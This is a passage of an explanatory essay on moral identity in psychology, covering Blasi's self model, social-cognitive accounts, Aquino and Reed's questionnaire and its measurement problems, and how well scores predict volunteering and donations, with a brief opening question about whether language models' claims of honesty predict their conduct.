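# When a Central Moral Identity Predicts Conduct, in People and in AI Systems

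## What moral identity is and three ways it can relate to conduct

Moral identity is a person's conception of themselves as someone with moral traits such as honesty, fairness and compassion. Psychologists study it because it might explain why some people act on their moral beliefs and others do not. They mostly measure it with questionnaires, which can miss this difference. For example, two shoppers might give the same answers about how much honesty matters to them and both get the top score. If a cashier then gives each of them ten dollars too much in change and nobody is looking, one might return the money and the other might keep it.

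A similar question arises for language models, AI systems that are trained to produce text and may also act through software tools. A model can easily produce statements about its own honesty, and its users have reason to ask whether those statements predict what it does. The concepts for thinking about this come from research on people, which began in earnest in the early 1980s.

Aquino and Reed (2002), in *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity*, define moral identity as a self-conception organized around a set of moral traits. They build on two claims by the psychologist Augusto Blasi. The first is that people differ in which traits make up their moral identity, so one person may care most about being compassionate and another about being fair. The second is that people differ in how much being moral matters to their sense of who they are, compared with the other parts of their identity,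 which is called moral identity centrality. A surgeon might also think of herself as a mother, a chess player and an honest person. If honesty is the last of these she could imagine giving up, her moral identity is highly central. The most widely used questionnaire splits centrality into a private dimension, internalization, and a public one, symbolization.

Centrality is different from how moral someone thinks they are. A person can care a great deal about being honest and believe that they often fail at it. Jordan, Leliveld and Tenbrunsel (2015), in *The Moral Self-Image Scale*, treat people's current view of their own morality as changing with their actions and the feedback they get. They found it related to moral identity but distinct from it. Their scale asks people to compare themselves with the person they want to be. According to *How relevant for you is to be a moral person?*, a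 Polish validation study of Aquino and Reed's questionnaire, the answers range from much less caring than one would like to be to much more caring. In a broad sense, a moral self-image includes both what people think their moral character is and how much they think it matters to them.

### Blasi's argument from judgment to action

Blasi was trying to explain why people can know what is right, feel drawn to do it, and then do something else. Lawrence Kohlberg, whose theory dominated moral psychology at the time, thought that people who understand a moral principle feel bound by it, so better moral reasoning should lead to better behavior. Martin Hoffman gave the main role to emotion, especially empathy. Hardy and Carlo (2005) review the evidence for both views in *Identity as a Source of Moral Motivation* and conclude that reasoning and emotion are associated with moral action, but only moderately.

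Blasi's answer, the Self Model of 1983, adds steps between the judgment and the act. The shopper first judges that keeping the money would be wrong, as she could also judge if a stranger had kept it. She may then make a judgment of responsibility, which is that she herself has to take the money back. The act is then, in Blasi's words, "strictly necessary for the individual".

Whether she gets that far depends on her moral identity. If being honest is central to who she is, she will see returning the ten dollars as her responsibility. If it is peripheral, she can agree that returning the money is right but feel little pressure to do it. She finally acts out of a wish for self-consistency. Blasi thought that people naturally want to live in line with their sense of who they are, so someone whose sense of self rests on honesty would betray herself by keeping the money.

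The model implies that moral judgments should predict conduct well among people with a central moral identity and less well among everyone else. In a 1992 passage that Aquino and Reed quote, William Damon and Daniel Hart wrote that the centrality of morality to the self may be "the single most powerful determiner of concordance between moral judgment and conduct". They added that people whose self-concept is built around their moral beliefs are highly likely to act on those beliefs consistently throughout their lives.

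Damon and Hart thought there were both theoretical and empirical reasons for this, but the empirical evidence was thin. Ten years later, Aquino and Reed wrote that few researchers had yet tried to measure the self-importance of moral identity and test its link with behavior. Three years after that, Hardy and Carlo found no firm evidence that moral identity precedes or causes moral behavior. The claim is best read as a bold hypothesis, though people have sometimes repeated it as if it were a result.

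Blasi later refined the model by separating the content of an identity from how a person experiences it. Two people may both see honesty as essential to who they are. One regards it as a fact about their nature that they have little control over. The other has chosen it over competing ideals, knows that it is fragile and feels responsible for protecting it. Blasi expected the second person to feel a much stronger need to act consistently with that identity. So the shopper who kept the money might have the right content but lack this sense of ownership. This is reasonable, but Hardy and Carlo point out that the available measures captured mostly content. Unless ownership is measured too, a defender of the theory can explain any mismatch between score and conduct by saying that ownership must have been missing.

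Nucci, a developmental psychologist, also disputes the idea that people act morally to stay consistent with themselves. One worry is that this motive makes morality a kind of egoism, since the shopper returns the money to protect her self-image, with little thought for the cashier who would have come up short. Blasi replied that moral identity grows out of caring about morality. On his view, the shopper returns the money both because it is right and because keeping it would damage her sense of self.

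The reply works for people who fit Blasi's description. It doesn't rule out others who care about little beyond seeing themselves as moral, and who will settle for an easier way to preserve that self-image than acting morally. Psychologists use the term *moral hypocrisy* for the motive to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires.

Blasi's model is also limited in scope. On his account, the mature sense of identity that makes self-consistency so compelling does not usually appear before adolescence, and most people never develop it. He also wanted moral action to come from conscious moral reasons, although he later allowed that a person's understanding of them could be implicit. But much everyday conduct involves little deliberation, and a model made of successive judgments poorly describes a shopper who turns around at the door without thinking about it.

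### The social-cognitive version

A second group of psychologists kept Blasi's idea of centrality and explained its effects through memory and attention. They treat a moral identity as a schema, a knowledge structure that holds a person's moral values, goals, traits and habitual ways of acting. Everyone has many schemas about themselves, perhaps as a parent, an employee and a bargain hunter, but can keep only a few in mind at once. Aquino, Freeman and colleagues (2009), in *Testing a Social-Cognitive Model of Moral Behavior*, call this active set the working self-concept. A moral identity guides behavior only while it is in that set.

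Centrality is then how easily the moral schema comes to mind. A more central schema takes less to activate and can influence conduct in more situations. This explains how a central identity could produce consistent conduct without much deliberation, since the person notices more often than other people do that honesty is at stake. But noticing is not enough to make anyone act, and a shopper can have honesty clearly in mind and still pocket the money. Aquino and colleagues accept this and bring back the motive from Blasi's theory, the wish for self-consistency. Their theory adds to Blasi's by specifying when that motive can work.

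It also gives the situation a larger role. Drawing on research into how human goals and values conflict, Aquino and colleagues argue that moral concerns and self-interested ones tend to push each other out of mind. When a situation brings up one and the person's character favors the other, they expect the situation to win most of the time, because its cue is more recent and keeps being renewed. Two predictions follow:

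- A moral reminder should have most effect on people with low centrality, since the others already have their moral identity in mind.
- A financial incentive should do most to displace the moral identity of people with high centrality, because in people with low centrality there is less to displace.

On this account, the two shoppers may be equally sincere and have equally central moral identities, but one of them happened to be thinking about money. Earlier experiments by Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland, which Hardy and Carlo describe, are consistent with this account. Altruistic values were associated with donating only in people for whom those values were central, and only when the experimenters had made them focus more on themselves.

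In *Moral chronicity and social information processing*, Narvaez, Lapsley and colleagues (2006) equate having a moral identity with having moral schemas that are always easily accessible. Instead of asking participants how much morality mattered to them, the researchers had them list the traits of someone they liked, someone they disliked, someone they sought out, someone they avoided and people they often met. A participant counted as a "moral chronic" if three of the first six traits listed were typical of good moral character.

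In one experiment participants read sentences about other people's behavior, some with instructions only to memorize them. Moral chronics recalled more when the researchers prompted them with a character trait than with a word related to the sentence's subject matter, which suggests that they had been drawing conclusions about character as they read. In another experiment they responded faster to words such as "disloyal" after a story in which someone refused to help. These results show that moral categories come to mind more readily for some people when they interpret what others do, but not whether those people behave any better.

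The best support for the step to conduct is indirect. Anne Colby and William Damon studied people with long records of extraordinary moral commitment, many of whom said they "just knew" what they had to do. Narvaez and colleagues suggest that constantly accessible moral schemas could explain this. This is plausible, but people may also remember difficult choices as simpler than they were.

*Moral Personality* (2009) leaves open whether moral identity means that morality is important to a person's self-understanding or that moral ideas are always accessible to them. A person can have either without the other. Someone might sincerely value honesty above everything else but seldom notice when it is at stake. A habitual gossip might notice every moral lapse among his neighbors without holding himself to any moral standard.

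### Decorative, tracking and causal self-images

Both versions of the theory assume that a moral identity makes people act differently than they would without it. This is one of three ways a moral identity could relate to conduct.

A *decorative self-image* neither reflects conduct nor influences it. A man might sincerely think of himself as generous but give no more than neighbors who don't see themselves that way. If he came to see himself as stingy, he would still give the same amount.

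A *tracking self-image* reflects conduct, or the causes of conduct, without influencing it. Suppose a nurse always reports her medication errors because her first hospital drilled the habit into her. She notices this and concludes she is an honest person. Her description is accurate, and a colleague could use it to predict what she will do. But if someone persuaded her that she was dishonest, she would still report her next error.

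With a *causal self-image*, changing the self-image would change the conduct. A man who used to shoplift now thinks of himself as someone who doesn't take what isn't his. Because of this, he turns back at the shop door to return the ten dollars. If that self-image no longer influenced him, he would keep the money.

Philosophers have drawn a similar contrast in work on self-knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection describes a view on which people who call themselves brave in battle, or committed vegetarians, create commitments and expectations that help make the description true. Victoria McGeer, who holds a view of this kind, compares such people to the driver of a car, who can make it go where she says it is going. A person with a causal self-image is like the driver, while a person with a tracking one is like a passenger, who can only report where the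 car seems to be heading.

Researchers can tell a decorative self-image from a tracking one by checking how self-image correlates with conduct. A correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities go together, such as across a group of people, on a scale from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means they rise together in a perfectly straight line, 0 means they have no straight-line relation, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises.

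Scores on measures of moral self-image should have a clear positive correlation with conduct if those self-images track it, and a correlation of about zero if they are decorative. To test this, researchers need a measure of conduct that doesn't rely on the person's own account. People who exaggerate their honesty on one questionnaire may do the same on the next, and their answers will then correlate however they actually behave. A single act is also weak evidence, because an honest person can occasionally act dishonestly. And a modest correlation across a group may mean that self-images are accurate in some people and decorative in others.

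A tracking self-image and a causal one both correlate with conduct, so a correlation of any size cannot distinguish them. To tell them apart, someone has to change the self-image, leave everything else as it was, and see whether conduct changes. The same test would distinguish a causal self-image from a decorative one, although in that case a correlation will usually give the first hint.

It is hard to change someone's self-image without changing anything else. Hardy and Carlo report that in a 1980 study by Joan Grusec and Erica Redler, children whom adults had described as helpful by character were more likely to help. This looks like an intervention on self-image, and it is some evidence that self-image affects conduct. But an adult who tells a child that she is a helpful person also shows her what the adult wants, and probably puts her in a good mood. Either of these could make her more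 helpful without changing how she sees herself.

### When acts come first

What people do can also influence how they see themselves. This is the basis of the social psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory. According to EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)*, people learn about their own attitudes and emotions partly by observing what they do and in what circumstances, and they rely on this most when their internal cues are weak. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says we might know that we like Thai food because we have noticed ourselves driving across town to get it.

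Moral traits are good candidates for this kind of inference. The same entry notes that philosophers of mind generally do not think people can introspect their character traits directly, as they can a sensation, and cites research suggesting that people sometimes know their own traits poorly. Someone who wonders whether she is honest has to think about what she has done. So the shopper who returned the money may have scored high because she remembered other occasions like it. Her score would then predict her conduct quite well without helping to produce it.

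To find out whether moral identity or conduct comes first, researchers can measure both twice and check whether the earlier value of one predicts the later value of the other, after allowing for where the other started. Michael Pratt and colleagues did this in a 2003 study of late adolescents, who rated how important six moral and six non-moral values should be in their lives and reported how often they volunteered, gave money, visited the sick or collected signatures for petitions. At each point in time, those who put more weight on moral values were also more involved in their communities. Earlier involvement predicted later moral values, most strongly for direct helping, but earlier moral values did not predict later involvement.

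This fits poorly with the theories above, though Hardy and Carlo rightly warn against reading too much into it. Adolescents are still forming their identities, and what holds for them may not hold for adults.

A more recent study, *Stability and cross-lagged relations among callous-unemotional traits, moral identity, moral emotion attribution* (Bäker, 2023), found no clear effect in either direction. It followed 130 adolescents in Germany from spring 2020 to spring 2021. At the start, those with a stronger moral identity reported slightly less aggression and rule-breaking (*r* = −.19). The correlation between moral identity at the start and the same problems a year later was −.13, which could be chance in a sample of this size. Bäker reports no significant path over time between moral identity and behavior problems. The study is a weak test, however, because Bäker could match only 130 of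 the roughly 750 students in the first round to their later answers, and the students reported their own behavior.

Even a clear result from such a design would be weaker evidence of causation than a result from an intervention. A warm and attentive upbringing could make a child think of herself as moral at fourteen and make her helpful at fifteen, without either influencing the other. Many studies measure everything at one time, so they can't show even which came first. *The association between moral identity and prosocial behavior among college students* (2026) tests a model in which moral identity leads to helping, but acknowledges that its data could also fit one in which helping influences moral identity.

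Moral identity and conduct may well influence each other, as Hardy and Carlo suggest. Suppose a teenager starts volunteering at a food bank because her friend does. After some months she notices that she has become a person who helps, and she keeps going when the friend drops out. Her self-image came from what she did, and it may since have become one of the reasons she does it. To test this, someone would have to change how she sees herself and then check whether she still volunteers.

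## How moral identity is measured

Most researchers measure moral identity with questionnaires, though a few use interviews (Hardy, Bean and Olsen, 2014). The usual questionnaire is the Self-Importance of Moral Identity Scale, which Aquino and Reed published in 2002. It has ten statements, five for internalization and five for symbolization, and a person can score very differently on the two.

### How Aquino and Reed built the scale

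Aquino and Reed first asked 228 business students at the University of Delaware to list traits of a moral person. The students listed 376 traits, which the researchers reduced to 19 by combining synonyms. The researchers then kept the nine that at least 30% of the students had named: caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind.

In a second pilot study, 137 people rated from 1 to 5 how necessary each trait was for being a moral person. Honesty averaged 4.8 and fairness 4.5, but generosity and hard work only 3.5. So the list mixes traits that nearly everyone thinks essential with others that many people think a moral person could lack.

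Aquino and Reed did not think the exact list of traits mattered much. They relied on spreading activation, a theory from memory research that says thinking of one concept brings related ones to mind. Loyalty is not on the list, but someone who cares most about loyalty should still think of it when she reads "honest" and "kind".

Respondents read the nine traits, with a note that the person who has them could be the respondent or someone else, and picture how such a person would think, feel and act. They then rate their agreement with each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), but do not rate how honest or kind they are. Two of the internalization statements are "I strongly desire to have these characteristics" and "Having these characteristics is not really important to me". One symbolization statement is "I often wear clothes that identify me as having these characteristics",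 and another is about belonging to organizations that show others that the respondent has them.

The first version had 13 statements, seven of them adapted from questionnaires on ethnic identity. Aquino and Reed gave it to 363 students and ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements people tend to answer alike. They found two groups, one about how important the traits are to the self and one about showing the traits to others. They dropped two statements that fit neither group cleanly, and later a third, about buying products, because the two-group model fit the answers better without it.

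For example, a respondent named Ana might rate the five internalization statements as follows. She gives a 5 to the statement that having these traits would make her feel good, a 5 to strongly desiring them and a 4 to their being an important part of who she is. The other two statements are worded negatively, so their scores are reversed. Her 1 for being ashamed of having the traits counts as 5, and her 2 for their not being important to her counts as 4. Her total is 23, so her average score is 4.6.

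On the symbolization items, Ana gives a 1 to clothes, reading and memberships, a 3 to what she does in her spare time, and a 2 to activities that show others she has the traits. Her symbolization score is the average of these five ratings, 1.6.

### What the first results imply

Aquino and Reed checked the structure in a mail survey of 347 graduates of Delaware's business college, who were 42 on average. A model with two dimensions fit their answers much better than a model with one. The correlation between the dimensions was .44, so scores on one accounted for about 19% (.44 squared) of the variation in scores on the other.

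Random error in the answers lowers that correlation. The standard correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities, .73 and .82, which gives about .57. The dimensions are therefore related but far from interchangeable. Averaging Ana's two scores into a single "moral identity" of 3.1 would describe neither score accurately.

The table gives the main results from Aquino and Reed's first three studies. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.

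| | Internalization | Symbolization |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 (347 graduates) | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Standard deviation (same graduates) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Correlation with the same score four to six weeks later (148 students) | .49 | .71 |
| Correlation with impression management (148 students) | .18 | .26 |
| Correlation with a reaction-time measure (124 students) | .33 | .11 |
| Correlation with religious belief (148 students) | .13 | .27 |

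The average internalization score is close to the top of the scale, and Ana's 4.6 is typical of this sample. Someone one standard deviation above the average scores the maximum of 5, so the scale can't distinguish people for whom morality matters a lot from people for whom it matters more than almost anything else. Blasi's theory is most about the second group. The average symbolization score leaves plenty of room for both higher and lower scores.

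*Dimensionality, Item Response Theory, Effect Size Attenuation, and Test Bias Analyses* (2022), a later study of 2,108 people, confirmed the two dimensions and the ceiling. Internalization scores distinguished less well between people at the high end, apparently because so many answers bunch there. This imprecision weakened correlations with 31 other measures slightly more for internalization than for symbolization. The study treats this as a minor flaw in a good scale. But if the ceiling does little damage, defenders of the theory can't use it to explain a weak correlation with conduct.

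The ceiling effect is also weaker in some groups than in others. Internalization averaged 4.0 among high school students in one of Aquino and Reed's studies, and 4.1 in the sample of 862 adults that *How relevant for you is to be a moral person?* used to represent the Polish population.

The retest correlations are a bigger problem for the idea of a stable moral core. When students answered the questionnaire again after four to six weeks, their first internalization score accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in their second. Aquino and Reed conclude that moral identity is not a fixed trait and may be more salient in some contexts than in others, which fits the social-cognitive theory's emphasis on the situation.

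But the low figure could also come from the questionnaire. If Ana answers 5 where she earlier answered 4, and 1 where she earlier answered 2, she moves from the average to the maximum. Scores are so close together that such small changes can change people's ranks. A rough correction for random error, using the reliabilities in these samples, raises the retest correlation to about .64 for internalization and .93 for symbolization. Random error therefore explains some of the instability in internalization, but probably not all.

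Neither explanation supports Damon and Hart's claim of lifelong consistency. If internalization really changes within weeks, it is not a lifelong core. If the changes are mostly noise, such a core might exist, but a single questionnaire score measures it poorly. Even if a stable moral identity fully determined how people act, a score with a retest correlation of .49 would correlate with their conduct at about .70 at most (the square root of .49).

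Surprisingly, the public dimension is the steadier one, probably because people rarely change their clubs and hobbies within six weeks.

### Whether symbolization only measures lifestyle

Ana's symbolization score is nearly two standard deviations below the graduates' average. She wears a uniform, reads crime novels and sleeps when most clubs meet, all of which can lower her score. The score doesn't show whether she covers for sick colleagues or is honest with her customers. If she joined the parents' association at her son's school, she might answer 4 on both memberships and activities, which would raise her score from 1.6 to 2.6 without any change in how much she cares about being moral.

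Some of the evidence supports this objection. In the representative Polish sample, the statements about clothes and memberships averaged 2.8, while the one about spare time averaged 3.5. Answers to the statement about reading also depend partly on people's reading habits. The Polish researchers changed its wording from "books and magazines" to "books and articles" because people had largely moved from print to the internet.

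Symbolization also correlates more strongly than internalization with religious belief, and a churchgoer has an organization and activities to mention. *Moral Identity Predicts Adherence to COVID‐19 Mitigation Procedures Depending on Political Ideology* found that in both the United States and New Zealand, people with higher symbolization were more conservative and people with higher internalization were more liberal. Conservatives may just belong to more organizations that count as moral, so this finding doesn't establish that they care more about looking moral.

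Still, lifestyle probably doesn't fully explain symbolization scores. People who agree with one symbolization statement tend to agree with the others, which we wouldn't expect if the five statements covered unrelated habits. Symbolization also had a correlation of .27 with sympathy for people in need, not much below the .32 for internalization. And Jordan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's past moral acts affected their symbolization but not their internalization, which suggests that symbolization partly reflects what people have done. A high score is therefore some evidence of moral activity, but a low score could have many explanations.

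*Morality in the echo chamber* links internalization to a wish for self-consistency, and symbolization to self-presentation and a desire for recognition. Many researchers read the scale this way, but the symbolization statements are about whether a person's activities show others that she has moral traits, not whether she wants them to. A woman who runs a food bank can truthfully agree that her work shows others she is caring, even if she would happily do it unseen.

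Symbolization correlates at .26 with impression management, the tendency to describe one's own behavior in implausibly flattering terms. This gives some support to the idea that some people score higher on symbolization because they want to look good. But impression management accounts for only about 7% of the variation in symbolization, so a symbolization score alone can't identify people who mainly want to look good.

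### Whether anyone would deny the internalization statements

Few people would say that they'd be ashamed to be honest and kind. In the representative Polish sample, this statement had the highest average of all ten, 4.5 after reverse scoring. It is almost as hard to deny that having such traits would feel good. Someone who rarely thinks about morality could truthfully say that he wouldn't be ashamed of these traits and would feel good having them. Both answers are easy to give because respondents never have to rank honesty against anything else they want, such as success or a comfortable life.

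Internalization correlated only .18 with impression management, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. A strong correlation would be expected if respondents were simply faking, so the result suggests that they were not. It is weaker evidence against self-deception, because people who sincerely overrate themselves may not exaggerate in ways the questionnaire detects. Even the small correlation may not reflect faking, since people who behave well may truthfully describe themselves in terms that would be implausible from anyone else.

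Aquino and Reed also used the Implicit Association Test, which is harder to control consciously. People sort words into categories on a computer by pressing one of two keys. In one kind of round, words about oneself share a key with moral traits. In the other, they share a key with the opposites of those traits. Someone who closely associates herself with morality should be faster in the first kind of round. The 124 students, who had filled in the questionnaire a month earlier, were about 400 milliseconds faster on average in that kind of round.

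The size of this difference correlated at .33 with internalization and .11 with symbolization, though the .11 correlation could be due to chance. So the internalization score reflects more than what people decide to tell a researcher. For comparison, Aquino and Reed cite earlier work on self-esteem in which questionnaires and reaction-time tests correlated at only .17 on average.

However, the two instruments measure different things. The test measures how readily people associate themselves with moral traits, which they could do without caring much about having those traits. The opposites of moral traits are also unpleasant words, so people with high self-esteem might be faster in the first round. The test is therefore better as a check on the questionnaire than as a replacement for it.

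A further study by Aquino and Reed answers the objection more directly. In it, 160 Florida high school students filled in the questionnaire and, two months later, began a series of weekly writing assignments. In one assignment, they described who they were and what was important to them. Three judges then rated how strongly each description expressed the nine moral traits. The ratings correlated .39 with internalization and .28 with symbolization, so students with higher scores were more likely to bring up morality unprompted. But the same teacher collected both the questionnaires and the essays, so some students may have been trying to make a good impression on the teacher both times.

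These results suggest that the internalization score is informative, mostly about people who score in the low and middle range. When someone scores 5, it is hard to tell whether morality is central to their life or they just had no reason to disagree.

### Rival measures

The Good Self Assessment has people rate moral and non-moral values side by side, which makes their agreement with the moral ones more informative. *What Develops in Moral Identities?* (Krettenauer and Hertz, 2015) describes the usual procedure in research on adolescents. Participants rate how important moral values, such as being honest, generous and fair, and non-moral values, such as being athletic, energetic and organized, are to who they are. Researchers then add up the moral ratings, sometimes relative to the non-moral ones. Suppose Ana's ratings average 4.5 for the moral values and 4.4 for the others, while her brother's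 average 4.0 and 2.5. Ana has the higher moral ratings, but morality stands out more in how her brother sees himself. A relative score captures this difference and removes the advantage of people who rate everything as important.

Value ratings don't show why a value is important to someone. Krettenauer and Hertz point out that one person may value honesty because she wants to avoid trouble and not disappoint others, and another because she would feel she had betrayed her own ideal if she lied. The two could give identical ratings but behave differently when nobody would find out. The second person's reason is close to the sense of ownership that Blasi thought mattered, which neither value ratings nor Aquino and Reed's scale measures.

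A single rating can also hide differences in how important a value is to someone in different parts of life. Someone who puts honesty first at home and much lower at work could get the same overall score as someone who rates it moderately in both, but the difference would matter to a researcher trying to predict expense fraud. Krettenauer and two colleagues interviewed people aged 14 to 65 and had them rate moral values separately for family, work or school, and community. The average importance of the values did not depend on age. But among adults, older people's ratings differed less between settings, and they more often explained that a value mattered to them because it applied everywhere.

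The 20-item Moral Ideal Self Scale measures how far being moral is part of who people want to be. In *Moral Identity as Moral Ideal Self*, Hardy, Walker and colleagues (2014) gave it to two samples of adolescents, 510 from local schools and 383 from across the United States, and had parents describe their children's behavior. In the school sample, adolescents with a more moral ideal self were more altruistic and less aggressive according to their parents, even after the researchers controlled for internalization. Parents also reported on cheating, but Hardy and colleagues do not list it among the outcomes that the ideal self predicted. Using parent reports is a strength, because an adolescent who exaggerates on the questionnaire can't also exaggerate in the parent's report. But an ideal is even easier to endorse than a trait, because people can endorse it without claiming to have reached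 it.

The Moral Identity Questionnaire, by contrast, stays close to behavior. Some of its 20 statements are about how important it is to treat people well, and others are about whether the respondent would act against their principles, for example by going along with a group decision they thought was wrong. *The Moral Identity Questionnaire Predicts Prosocial Behavior Better Than the Moral Identity Scale* (Tissot, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2023) compared the questionnaire with Aquino and Reed's scale in two surveys and found that the questionnaire correlated more strongly with various kinds of helpful and harmful behavior.

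This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the participants reported that behavior themselves, and asking people whether they would act on their principles is much like asking whether they have. A more worrying result is that no part of one questionnaire correlated above .36 with any part of the other. Two measures of the same thing should agree better than that, so a finding about "moral identity" from one may not hold for the other.

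The psychologists Jeremy Frimer and Lawrence Walker interview participants about their lives rather than asking them how moral they want to be. Coders then look for two themes in the interviews, agency (pursuing one's own goals) and communion (advancing other people's goals). In Frimer and Walker's theory, as Krettenauer and Hertz describe it, these two motives normally compete, and people with a mature moral identity reconcile them by fulfilling their own ambitions through helping others.

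For example, two lawyers might both say that they want to win their next case, one so that she will make partner and the other so that her client can stay in his home. Both express agency, but only the second lawyer's agency serves someone else. Neither is asked whether she is caring or fair, which makes it harder to appear moral just by agreeing. But the method takes far more time than a ten-item questionnaire and depends on the coders' judgment. It also still relies on what people choose to say about their goals, so the first lawyer could talk about her client too if she thought the interviewer wanted to hear it.

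### Differences by gender, age and country

*Who Cares More About Having Moral Traits?* (2026), by Mariola Paruzel-Czachura and Cillian McHugh, is the largest comparison of scores so far, covering answers to Aquino and Reed's scale from 67 countries. The data came from 46,490 adults, according to Petrova's *Women globally place higher importance on moral identity than men* (2026). Women scored higher than men on internalization in 41 countries and lower in two. On symbolization, women scored higher in 21 countries and lower in one.

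Aquino and Reed found the reverse for symbolization among 124 students at the University of Pennsylvania, where men averaged 3.3 and women 2.9. The newer result deserves much more weight because it covers so many more people and countries. The differences are moderate at most. In the representative Polish sample, women scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than men on both dimensions.

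Women's higher scores don't show that women are more moral, or even that morality matters more to them, because most of the nine traits are forms of warmth toward other people, such as being caring, compassionate, helpful and kind. Paruzel-Czachura and McHugh had predicted the gender difference because women on average place more emphasis on care. A list that gave more weight to courage or keeping promises might produce a smaller gap. The study of 2,108 people found no gender bias in the scale, meaning that the statements worked similarly for men and women, but that kind of test can't show whether a different list of traits would have produced the same gap.

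Moral identity scores differ little by age. In the pooled data from all 67 countries, older people scored slightly lower, but within countries they scored slightly higher. This can happen when countries with older participants have lower scores overall. The within-country result is more informative because it compares people who live in the same society.

Researchers have repeatedly found no relation between age and moral identity in adolescence, when Blasi and others expected moral identity to form. Krettenauer and Hertz cite several large studies that used value ratings, and one that used Aquino and Reed's scale and found no difference between 15- and 20-year-olds. They think the measures miss what develops, such as people's reasons for caring about moral values. But they acknowledge that the existing data can't rule out the possibility that moral identity is mostly a difference between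 individuals that changes little with age.

Differences between countries were generally modest too. Internalization and symbolization were both higher in more collectivist countries, where people put more emphasis on the group. Countries where people accept larger inequalities of power had higher symbolization but lower internalization. In societies that prize competition and visible success, symbolization was higher only among younger people, perhaps because they still have a reputation to build. Internalization was higher in countries with stricter social norms according to two indices of strictness but lower according to a third, so this result doesn't support a firm conclusion.

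All these comparisons assume that the nine traits describe a moral person equally well everywhere, but the traits came from students at one American university. The students' list of 19 traits included "loyal" and "religious", but Aquino and Reed left them out because fewer than 30% of the students named either. Petrova notes that duty, loyalty and religious devotion may be more central to being a good person in some non-Western cultures.

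Jia and Krettenauer (2017), in *Recognizing Moral Identity as a Cultural Construct*, go further and argue that the concept itself is culturally biased. In their view, the Western idea of moral identity stresses the individual, while people in Eastern cultures see a highly moral person as oriented toward society. Spreading activation may not fully solve this problem. A man who thinks being good mainly means looking after his parents and keeping his religious duties may read "friendly" and "generous" and picture a pleasant neighbor. If he then gives middling answers, he will score low, even though being moral, as he understands it, is the most important thing about him.

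## How well moral identity scores predict reported and observed conduct

A questionnaire can be inaccurate for some people and still predict conduct across a group. Aquino and Reed tested theirs by asking adults whether they had volunteered and by having a teacher secretly record which students gave food to charity. Internalization scores predicted both, but symbolization scores predicted only self-reported volunteering.

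Later research supports the finding about internalization, but the link is weaker than Damon and Hart's claims suggest. Researchers know much less about what symbolization predicts.

### Reported volunteering and recorded donations

The adults were 330 of the Delaware business graduates who had answered the mail survey. They reported whether in the last two years they had volunteered at a homeless shelter, helped feed the hungry, organized a food drive, mentored troubled young people or visited patients in a nursing home. Anyone who answered no could list similar activities, which also counted. In total, 61% reported some volunteering.

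Aquino and Reed estimated how the odds of having volunteered changed with each moral identity score, holding the other score, age, gender and impression management constant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 61% chance means odds of about 1.6. Each extra point of internalization was associated with 104% higher odds of volunteering, and each extra point of symbolization with 75% higher odds.

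Per standard deviation, the odds of volunteering rose by about 35% for internalization and 47% for symbolization, and the simple correlations were .19 and .23. Internalization looks like the better predictor per point because the graduates' internalization scores were so close together that a full point is more than two standard deviations.

Symbolization had an advantage in this comparison because one of its statements is about being actively involved in activities that show others one's moral traits. A graduate who mentors teenagers could think of that work both when she rates this statement and when she reports her volunteering, so part of the correlation may come from asking about the same activity twice.

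Deliberate exaggeration probably explains little of either result, because impression management correlated only .03 with reported volunteering. Flattering memories are harder to rule out. Someone who thinks of herself as generous may recall an afternoon volunteering at a shelter more easily than other people do, or wrongly place it within the last two years.

The survey also asked 194 of the volunteers about their experience. Those with higher symbolization said they found the work more satisfying and felt more deeply involved in it. Those with higher internalization were more likely to say they had chosen it freely. The link between symbolization and satisfaction suggests that symbolization measures more than a wish to look good, although people who want to look good might also claim to enjoy helping.

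The donation study avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on what people say they did. It covered 145 of the Florida high school students whose essays had been rated for moral content. Three months after they filled in the questionnaire, their teacher announced a two-day collection of cans for a local charity and told them giving would not affect their grades. Students dropped off their cans before school or at lunch. The teacher secretly noted who did so and later counted the cans. Of the 145 students, 54% gave something.

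Internalization correlated .25 with giving anything and .28 with the number of cans. For symbolization, the correlations were .14 and .06. After controlling for symbolization, age, gender and how easily students gave in to social influence, Aquino and Reed estimated that each extra point of internalization raised the odds of giving by 80%. For a student with an average chance of giving, an extra point would raise that chance from 54% to about 68%. Gender predicted giving even better, with girls' odds 2.33 times as high as boys'. Girls also scored higher on internalization, so the simple correlation of .25 partly reflects gender.

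The 80% figure is uncertain. It comes from a coefficient of .59 with a standard error of .32, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample. The coefficient is 1.84 times its standard error, and the usual two-sided test requires 1.96. Aquino and Reed mark the result as significant at the 5% level, which is true only of a one-sided test, a test that does not check whether students with higher internalization give less. They had predicted the direction, so a one-sided test is defensible. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from slightly lower odds of giving to more than three times the odds. The result for the number of cans easily passes the two-sided test.

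In a sample of 145, the gap between correlations of .25 for internalization and .14 for symbolization could easily be due to chance. The gap for the number of cans, .28 against .06, is harder to attribute to chance. So the best evidence that internalization predicts real giving better than symbolization does is how much students at one school gave on one occasion.

Aquino and Reed suggest that symbolization is more closely related to outcomes that involve self-presentation, which would explain why it predicted reported volunteering but not secretly recorded giving. This is possible, but the studies also differed in other ways, since the volunteering study asked adults about two years of varied activities and the donation study followed teenagers for two days. The donations weren't fully private, because the students brought food to a collection their teacher had organized, even though they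 didn't know the teacher was keeping a record. The donation study therefore can't show that internalization predicts what people do when they are sure nobody is watching.

### The average across 111 studies

*Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?* (Hertz and Krettenauer, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 111 studies, which means it averages their results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The studies came from psychology, business, education, sociology and sport science, and had more than 34,000 participants in total. The meta-analysis counted behavior as morally relevant if it helped or harmed others, or if an organization's or profession's ethical code covered it. It excluded drug use and unsafe sex, since people may avoid them just to protect themselves.

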